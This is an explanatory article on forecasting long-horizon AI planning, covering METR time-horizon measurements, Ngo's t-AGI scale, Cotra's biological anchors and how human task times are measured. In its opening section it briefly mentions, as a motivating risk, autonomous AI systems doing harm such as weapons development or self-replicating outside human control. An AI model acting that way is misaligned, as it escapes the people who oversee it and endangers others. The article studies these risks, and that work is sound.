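# Forecasting when AI systems will plan over months, using human performance as the yardstick

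## Long-horizon planning and the idea of a human yardstick

Long-horizon planning means choosing and revising actions over a long period to reach a distant goal. People do it when they build a house or run a company. To predict when AI systems will do it over months, most forecasters start by comparing the systems with people. They ask how long tasks would take a skilled human, find the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, and extend the trend in that length over time. Human working time is a human anchor, a fact about human ability, effort or biology used as a reference point for measuring AI ability. Some older forecasts used anchors based on the human brain instead.

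The date when AI systems can plan over months matters partly because a system that could run a research project for that long could also do much of the work of building its successor. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests AI systems, already credits AI with most of a recent doubling in the AI company Anthropic's pace of progress, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A system that pursues goals on its own could also do harm without human direction. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give weapons development and self-replication outside human control as examples in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper behind many current forecasts.

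### Models, agents and plans

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. The model picks an action, the software around it (the "scaffold") carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. An agent can therefore take hundreds of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

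Suppose a retailer asks a developer for an online shop that will open in six months. The developer splits the job into subgoals, such as a product catalogue, a panel for managing stock and a checkout, and tracks progress with a list of tickets. In the second month, payments fail in testing because of a decision made in week three, so the developer has to go back and undo it. Then the retailer decides to sell abroad, and the developer has to add currencies and foreign taxes to the plan. Setting subgoals, tracking progress, recovering from errors and revising the plan are all ordinary skills, but the developer has to keep using them together for six months.

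*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", describes human success on long projects in much the same way. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook one stage at a time (the website, then the investors, then the staff) and regrouped when something failed. The post contrasts this with an early-2025 version of Anthropic's model Claude playing a Pokémon video game. Claude wandered for hours through levels that a person finishes in minutes, repeated things it had already done and got stuck in loops.

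Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause, and the causes differed between models. In 12 of 31 failed runs, the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 repeated actions that had already failed. o1, a later OpenAI model, did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, but it abandoned the task too early in 16 of the 32. The samples are small and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the counts can't be used to rank the two models. They do suggest that a model can get better at recovering from errors and still give up too early.

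### Three durations

A phrase like "a ten-hour task" can refer to three different lengths of time, and press coverage often mixes them up.

*Human time* is how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. *Run time* is how long the AI works on it. *Calendar span* is how long the goal takes from start to finish, including waiting.

An agent's run time on a task usually differs from the human time, which is how long a person would take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and look fewer things up. A long run also doesn't prove that a task is hard. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts Anthropic's statement that by late 2025 Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours while building a workplace chat app. METR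 estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released around the same time, would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is run time and the second is human time. In a 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace, where "serial" means one step after another.

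Forecasts stated in days or months usually refer to working time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses typical conversions of 8 hours for a working day, 40 for a week, 167 for a month and 2,000 for a year. An agent that runs day and night would finish a "one-month" task in seven days even if it worked no faster than a person, because a calendar week has 168 hours.

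Calendar span can be longer or shorter than human time. If the online shop needs 400 hours of work, four developers might finish it in under three weeks. One developer might need six months, because the bank is slow to approve the payment account and the retailer keeps changing the requirements. A faster developer would spend less time on the work but would still have to wait for the bank. Published measurements of AI ability use human time, but people usually take "pursuing a goal for months" to mean a long calendar span.

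### What counts as one task

METR counts only coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Otherwise, anyone could lengthen a task by combining small ones, and human time would be a useless measure. Under this rule, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people (or 1,000 copies of an AI) could each take one problem and finish within the hour. Searching ten million words for one sentence does not count as one long task for the same reason. METR's example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

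The rule also prevents an unfair test of AI systems. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems would get all 1,000 problems in the bundle right about once in 23,000 attempts, if its errors were independent. If the bundle were scored as a single task, this very reliable agent would have a success rate near zero.

The rule is clear for an hour's work but less clear for a month's, as Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a team can split a month-long software project by writing a design document and giving the checkout to one person and the stock panel to another. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that were entirely true, agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could keep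 making progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing and others doing the work.

Cotra thinks dividing a long project into tickets probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would exclude work that can be done in parallel.

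### Why test scores forecast poorly

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually a percentage. Percentages are useful for comparing two current models but bad for forecasting, for two reasons.

One problem with benchmarks is saturation, when the best systems fail too few of a test's tasks for it to measure them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, and a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0%. A benchmark can compare models only while their scores fall in between, and they don't stay there long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks, checking whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models was larger than the expected noise in the scores. Nearly half of the benchmarks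 showed saturation, and older ones did so more often. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help.

The other reason is that percentages on different tests have no common unit. A score of 70% on a reading test is not equivalent to 70% on a coding test, and a rise from 70% to 80% may be a small step or a huge one. When AI systems approach the maximum score on a test, researchers build a harder one and have to start a new trend line. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an explainer on METR's work, adds that nobody can forecast scores on future benchmarks because they don't exist yet.

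Measuring tasks by how long they take humans avoids the second problem. Almost any task can be timed this way, so easy and hard tests can share a scale. The examples in Kwa and colleagues range from picking out a shell script from four file names (3 seconds) to fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) to rewriting a trading program to run 30 times faster (8 hours). The same scale can also cover very different models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR calls these figures time horizons and gets them by fitting a curve to test results.

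The time a task takes a person roughly tracks its difficulty for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. The philosopher Toby Ord calls human time a "common currency" in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for AI.

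Equal proportional increases in human task time are also not equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A better unit also doesn't solve saturation. By May 2026, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the same problem.

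### The t-AGI proposal

The researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale of this kind in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), two years before METR's paper. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Ngo wanted to treat AGI as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. He defined a *t*-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task.

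Ngo suggests that a one-second AGI would have to beat experts at snap judgements such as recognising objects. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exams, legal opinions and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. A one-year AGI would have to beat them at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

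The time limit applies only to the humans, not to the AI. Ngo also specified that the humans must be experts, since most laypeople have hardly tried most tasks. The definition for groups adds a second number, so a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo describes superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

The framework assumes that tasks that take humans the same amount of time are roughly equally difficult for AI. A commenter under the post, who had spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar (a laser distance sensor), disputed this by comparing two one-month tasks. The commenter thought AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, but that a month of original lidar research looked out of reach for language models without new algorithms, because it means building up new concepts that exist nowhere on the internet. Ngo agreed that AI would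 not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but predicted that the gaps between them would be shorter than people would expect without the framework. Much of the value of human time as a yardstick depends on whether this empirical prediction is right.

A *t*-AGI must also do far more than a model with a time horizon of *t*, because Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, while METR tests mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI observes that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them long after measured horizons passed an hour. It offers three explanations: horizons differ a lot between fields, they are shorter when the user needs high reliability, and real tasks come bundled with other tasks.

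### The four parts of a forecast

In the same comment thread, Ngo made a quick forecast with the four parts that any forecast of this kind needs: a human scale, AI's current position on it, a target position and a growth rate. The table compares it with the extrapolation that Kwa and colleagues published in 2025.

| Part | Ngo, 2023 | Kwa and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human scale | Time that experts get, on most cognitive tasks | Human time of software and research tasks |
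| Present reading | About 1 second | About 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, at 50% success |
| Target | Coherent work over days, with a day taken as 10,000 seconds | 167 hours, one working month |
| Growth rate | Tenfold every 1.5 years | Doubling about every 7 months |
| Resulting date | 2029 to 2030 | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |

Ngo called the growth rate a very rough estimate that could easily be off by a factor of two. That rate works out to one doubling every 5.4 months, not far from what METR later measured on a much narrower set of tasks. Another commenter rejected the constant rate and expected growth to start slowly and then speed up.

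With a constant doubling time, the arithmetic is short:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present reading)

In April 2025, o3's time horizon was 110 minutes. The target of 167 hours is about 91 times as long, or 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, reaching it would take about 46 months, until early 2029.

The formula also shows which errors change the forecast most. If o3's true time horizon had been half as long, the date would move back by one doubling, or seven months. Moving the target from a working month to a working year adds about two years. But if the doubling time were 14 months instead of seven, the wait would double, and the date would move from early 2029 to late 2032. The formula cannot correct a mistake in the human scale. If the hours that METR assigns to its tasks do not correspond to the hours in a real months-long project, the formula will still give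 a date, but not for the ability the forecaster wanted to predict.

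## Anchors taken from the human brain and lifetime

Before METR began timing tasks, the best-known forecast with a human reference point was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It used the human brain as its reference point and tried to estimate when "transformative AI" (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That target is broader than planning over months, but the input Cotra was least sure of bears directly on long-range skills. It was whether an AI has to practise for months or years to learn a skill that people use over months or years.

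### From a brain to a date

The method counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The next step is to assume that a transformative model would need roughly as much computation to run as a brain does. Cotra set the figure at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain estimate, because AI designs still seemed crude in 2020. At the usual ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in neural networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

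Larger models need more training examples. Cotra estimated from existing language models that the number of examples needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so doubling a model's parameters would raise the number of examples by about 74%.

The last step is to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of the largest economy's output. The forecast date is the first year in which the largest affordable run provides the required computation. Epoch AI lists the resulting probabilities that the run will be affordable as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Other obstacles could delay the AI itself, and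 a cheaper route could bring it sooner, but Cotra guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out and gave 2050 as the median for transformative AI.

### Effective horizon length

The computation needed for training depends on the length of each example as well as the number of examples. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, whereas a model that spends two years writing a novel and is judged only at the end gets one piece of feedback for two years of computation. Effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model needs before it gets one useful signal about its performance. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is as much experience as a person would get through in a second, however fast the computer runs.

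The formula is:

training compute = computation per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of samples

Effective horizon length describes the feedback during training, whereas METR's time horizon measures a finished system. A system trained with a short effective horizon length could in principle have a long time horizon, and much of the argument over the report is about whether that happens.

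Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into three versions:

| Version | Effective horizon length | Median | Median training compute | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

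(Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower limit of the long version, but only 1.7 weeks fits the one-year median and the equal widths of the three ranges.)

Cotra's medium-horizon figures imply about 10¹⁴ samples. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a one-year horizon gives about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, roughly a million times as much, but the medians in the table differ by a factor of ten million, probably because of rounding.

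A factor of a million is about 20 doublings. If Cotra's three trends all continue at their full rates, affordable computation doubles about 1.3 times a year relative to what training requires, so the move from 32 seconds to one year delays the date by about 15 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling and can grow only as fast as the economy, the same 20 doublings take about 24 years. Cotra also expected the hardware and algorithm trends to flatten eventually, which would lengthen the delay further. This comparison holds the model's size and the number of samples fixed.

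### Why practice might have to last for years

Cotra's case for long horizons starts with how much practice AI systems needed in 2020. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

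Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and doubted that researchers could write such a good learning algorithm by hand. They would instead have to train a model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. To find out which of two models learns better, researchers have to let both learn something. If the skill takes months to master, each comparison takes months of experience. Natural selection involved the same delay, since the animals whose evolution shaped human learning had generations of several months or years. Cotra took that length of time as the naive default for the effective horizon length.

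Cotra also considered a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a one-hour horizon and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take about 65 billion hour-long samples by the scaling estimate and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. On this account, nobody had built such a model because it would have cost more than it was worth.

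### Why short practice might be enough

Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter. People who know which actions bring later benefits can reward those actions immediately. Small children, for example, brush their teeth for an adult's approval long before they care about their future dental health. A model could also learn the short reasoning steps that can make up a long decision, then learn to imitate the result of the whole chain. Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones without extra training, as the rules of arithmetic do from two-digit numbers to twenty-digit ones.

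Another possibility is that the long-range part of a skill is simple, so a model needs few long examples to learn it. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota offers limited support for this. It beat human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about twenty. But it won mostly through fast combat tactics, and its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

Real training would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of samples last a year and the rest take seconds, the average is still nearly four days. Cotra modeled the mixture as tiers of samples, each with a horizon ten times longer than the tier below, from one second up to a billion seconds. A fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest tier, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that fraction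 is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. Nobody in 2020 had the data to choose between them, and Cotra found that differing intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about dates among the people consulted.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

Three further anchors complete the report, and Cotra spent less time on them.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up. A billion seconds (about 32 years) at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, because AI systems already needed far more experience than a child, and then cut off the lowest values, which left a median of 10²⁸ FLOP. Several companies could already have paid for that much computation, but none had built a transformative model. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

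The genome anchor assumes a model that takes as much computation to run as before but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The median is still high, at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, because the anchor keeps a long horizon of 1 to 32 years. Cotra gave it a weight of 10%. One reason for doubt was that the same reasoning implied the model that learns new video games would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, yet researchers who had tried to build something like it had failed.

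The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a small worm, over 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra also gave this anchor 10%, and gave the last 10% to the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

The weights are judgements, and Cotra presented them that way. They strongly affect the median because the anchors span 13 powers of ten.

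### Objections to the brain as a yardstick

Nobody knows how much computation a brain does, which is an obvious objection to these anchors. An investigation for Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate it, and Cotra's own range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Cotra estimated that a tenfold error in model size changes the training compute by about a hundredfold, because a larger model takes more compute to run and also needs more examples. A hundredfold difference would take roughly five years to make up at the full rates above. Cotra responded to the uncertainty by using a wide probability distribution and checking it against animals. By this yardstick, the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong. However, there is no agreed way to compare a language model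 with a bee, so it is hard to say what result would have seemed obviously wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach because he considered the computation a brain uses poor evidence of what a machine built on other principles will need. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions about how AI would develop that Cotra had explicitly not made. His Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised and defends the estimates only as limits on when transformative AI is likely to arrive. Cotra's report is easier to defend as a bound, but a range from the 2030s to beyond 2100 is little help to anyone who has to plan for a particular decade.

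### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%.

Much of the change came from giving more weight to shorter horizons. In 2020, Cotra imagined a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, including learning new fields quickly. By 2022, a model that could automate most of AI research seemed enough to Cotra, because faster AI research would soon produce the remaining abilities. AI research suits training with short feedback loops, since code runs or fails within minutes and the internet has many examples. Cotra therefore also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. A separate correction raised the estimate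 of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold, which alone brings the date forward by two or three years.

Cotra's post reports little evidence since 2020 that models could learn to master slow, difficult skills with less training than expected. Cotra argued that AI research could speed up before anyone solved the problem of long-horizon training.

Some commenters thought that the revision kept too much of the original method. In 2022, the Chinchilla result showed that a language model's training data should grow in direct proportion to its parameters, rather than as their 0.8 power. Because Cotra's method takes the number of parameters from the brain, this finding raised the amount of data required and made the forecast later. One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found it strange that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should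 delay the forecast. Another pointed out that a brain cannot get more data without a longer life, so evolution may have compensated with a larger brain, which a much smaller model trained on far more data might match. These objections are strong because they apply even if the estimate of the brain's computation is exactly right.

### What training has shown since

The 2020 forecast was too slow, though the horizon is only part of the reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, draws on a report card by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). The estimates for spending and hardware were about right, and the large error was in algorithmic progress. Faster algorithmic progress also makes the horizon matter less. If algorithms halve the required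 computation every year, a figure one commenter raised in 2022, lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to one year adds about 10 years to the forecast instead of 15.

Developers still begin by training a model to predict the next piece of text, with feedback at every step. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts whole tasks and gets a reward for good results. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5's text-prediction stage was probably not much better than that of earlier models, a sign that OpenAI saw more to gain from reinforcement learning. This combination produced Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour time horizon. No developer is known to have trained a model on episodes that last subjective years.

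Skills learned from feedback over short periods have carried over to longer work, at least up to a day or so. This is good evidence against the strong version of the long-horizon assumption, in which a model can learn to work over a given length of time only from feedback at that length. But reinforcement learning on whole tasks lengthens the wait for feedback from about a second to the length of the task, which gives the medium-horizon version some support.

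The evidence is also strongest where feedback is quick. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes success on very large software engineering jobs whose results are easy to check. An agent on such a job can run the tests after every change, so it gets hundreds of quick signals before the job is done. Someone building a company may wait a year to learn whether an early decision was right, and such slow feedback is still an obstacle for current systems. It is still unclear whether training on short tasks will carry over to goals like these.

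Cotra has since moved to forecasting with METR's time horizons, and Cotra's January 2026 predictions for software soon looked much too conservative as well. The AI Futures Project has kept part of the older method. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasting model still estimates how much effective compute is required to reach an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. But the model now bases this estimate on time horizons rather than on the brain's computation.

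## Timing people: how the human scale is made

Every time horizon is based on a list of tasks, each with the time it takes a skilled person. METR collects the tasks, pays people it calls baseliners to attempt them, and times the attempts. The times are mostly measured for tasks of a few minutes to a few hours, but mostly estimated for tasks of a working day or more. A forecast about months-long goals depends on these longer tasks.

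### Writing the tasks

A METR task consists of instructions, starting materials such as code and data, and a program that scores the result. According to Kwa and colleagues, the instructions typically run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. They have to include everything an outsider needs to know, because there is no colleague or customer to ask.

The scoring program rates each result from 0 to 1, and many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For most of the others, METR sets a target score that counts as success for both people and AI systems. At least one person, often a METR employee, completed each task to confirm that it could be done from the instructions. Automatic scoring makes it easy to test a new model on hundreds of tasks, but it excludes work that needs a human judge, so the tasks are tidier than most real work.

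TH1, the task suite that METR introduced in March 2025, had 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees answering in a web app |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors' working times, or estimates |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | A fixed time limit |

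METR wrote the SWAA tasks because HCAST was too hard for old models such as GPT-3, which failed every HCAST task. Without easier tasks, the trend could not reach back before 2023. In one SWAA task, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR's usual timing software adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which is too much for a two-second task, so METR built a web app that measures only the time spent reading and answering the question. Each task's time is based on attempts by three or four employees. The question writers did not run any AI models on the questions while drafting them, and they dropped 5 of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them.

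HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Its tasks are meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, and Kwa and colleagues expect people with a few years' experience in the field could solve most of them.

RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems, such as making a program that trains a language model run as fast as possible. Baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI. The eight hours are therefore a time limit that METR chose, rather than the usual measurement of how long the work takes. Baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark.

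### Recruiting and timing the baseliners

The contractors who attempted the longer tasks work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It also recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, such as using AI tools when the rules forbade it.

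For TH1, METR used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

Measured times also include time that has little to do with a task's difficulty. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore involve as little as two and a half minutes of actual work. This may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding.

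### The geometric mean of successes

METR combines the successful attempts at a task with a geometric mean, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root:

human time = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose three people complete a task in 2, 3 and 6 hours, and a fourth gives up after 10 hours. The calculation uses only the three successful times. Their product is 36, and its cube root is 3.3, so the task gets a human time of 3.3 hours.

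An ordinary average of the three would be 3.7 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicted the AI models' results better.

The human times leave out failed attempts for two reasons. First, estimating how the chance of success rises with time on each task would have taken many more attempts than the researchers could collect. Second, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, an interruption or not knowing the field. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

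However, leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If the fourth person in the example had finished at 10 hours instead of giving up, the human time would have been 4.4 hours, and that person must actually have needed more than 10. An alternative is to divide the total hours worked by the number of successes. The four people worked 21 hours and produced three solutions, which gives seven hours per solution, more than twice METR's figure.

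When the human time recorded for a task is too short, an AI that completes it gets too little credit. Kwa and colleagues expect the problem to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of baseliners succeed. Newer models' time horizons depend on those tasks, so METR may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. A later METR study of other fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), adjusts for this where success rates are available, by treating a task as longer when fewer people succeed at it.

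### Contractors and people who know the project

There is also a bias in the other direction, because baseliners are new to each project and someone who already knew it would usually be faster.

Kwa and colleagues measured this on real work from one of METR's software projects. They took a handful of issues (requests for a repair or a small change), recorded how long the project's maintainers needed, and paid outside contractors to attempt the same issues. Four of the issues have times for both groups.

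| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer on each issue, a much narrower range than the usual summary that they take 5 to 18 times as long. The extra time looks more like a fixed period spent learning an unfamiliar project than a constant slowdown. If so, it would add only about 15% to a ten-hour task. However, four issues are too few to settle this, and the contractor on issue 8 handed in a solution that still needed changes. Bigger jobs may also require deeper knowledge of the project, which takes longer to acquire.

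The AI models' success rates on these issues were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. Issue 11 involved writing simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, but the models failed all of about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who has worked on the project for years.

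This distinction is hard to apply to a task that lasts months, because a person who starts as an outsider will know the project well by the second month. The human time for such a task includes both the learning and the faster work that follows. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecasting target partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long.

### Witkin's objections

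Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's baseliners are too few and too alike, and that their pay is structured badly for the purpose. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR employees' professional networks, and they made 563 attempts. Witkin estimates that METR got completion times from about three successful attempts per task, many of them by the same people, and considers this far below the normal sampling standards of social science.

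METR estimated the times of 21 HCAST tasks without using baselines, so the remaining 76 probably average closer to four baselines each, which is still very few. In the example above, with successes at 2, 3 and 6 hours, the range within one standard error of the 3.3-hour mean is about 2.4 to 4.6 hours. Witkin is right that the human time for any single task is unreliable.

Individual task times are noisy, as Kwa and colleagues accept, but a time horizon uses many tasks, so independent errors in their times mostly cancel out. To test how much the noise matters, they multiplied each time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread between baseliners. They also repeated the analysis with only the baseliners they trusted most, then with the fastest time on each task, then with the slowest. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes.

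Averaging can't remove an error that all the baseliners share, such as one introduced by recruitment. Friends and former colleagues of METR staff may well be faster than typical engineers. If they are twice as fast at everything, every human time is half what a typical engineer would need, and so is every time horizon. But the growth rate stays the same, and a forecast based on a typical engineer's month would shift by only one doubling time. METR also claims to measure skilled professionals with little knowledge of the project, not engineers in general. Witkin's criticism therefore applies more to headlines about what "humans" can do than to the trend. It would apply to the trend too if the baseliners' advantage were larger on long tasks than on short ones, and the published checks provide little evidence on that.

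Witkin objects that METR paid by the hour, which let people earn more by working slowly. Baseliners got $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the bonus for being the fastest was the full rate times the same average.

At a rate of $80 an hour, on a task that people spend four hours on, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $720. Someone who finishes in four hours without being first earns $480, and would earn $640 by stretching the work to six. A person with no hope of being fastest could therefore make more money on that task by going slowly. But their hourly return would drop from $120 to about $107, so stretching the work is a bad idea for anyone with other tasks waiting.

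METR worries about the opposite problem, that the scheme encouraged people to give up early. Early quitting removes slow attempts and so makes the human times too short, whereas slow work makes them too long. Both probably happened, and it is unclear which had the larger effect.

Better incentives for the human baseliners could greatly change a direct comparison between AI and people. The discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different measure, the task length at which the AI's success rate crosses the baseliners'. If well-paid people were about twice as good as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on that measure would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI matches people would move much less, from early to late 2026.

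### Times that nobody measured

When METR has no reliable baseline for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. The estimators also look at similar tasks that people have completed under proper conditions.

These substitutes are common in TH1.1, the larger suite from January 2026. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of its 228 tasks, or about 66, use an expert's estimate because METR could not get timings or judged them invalid. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the other 26 are among the 66, about 84% of the long tasks have estimated times, compared with roughly 20% of the shorter ones.

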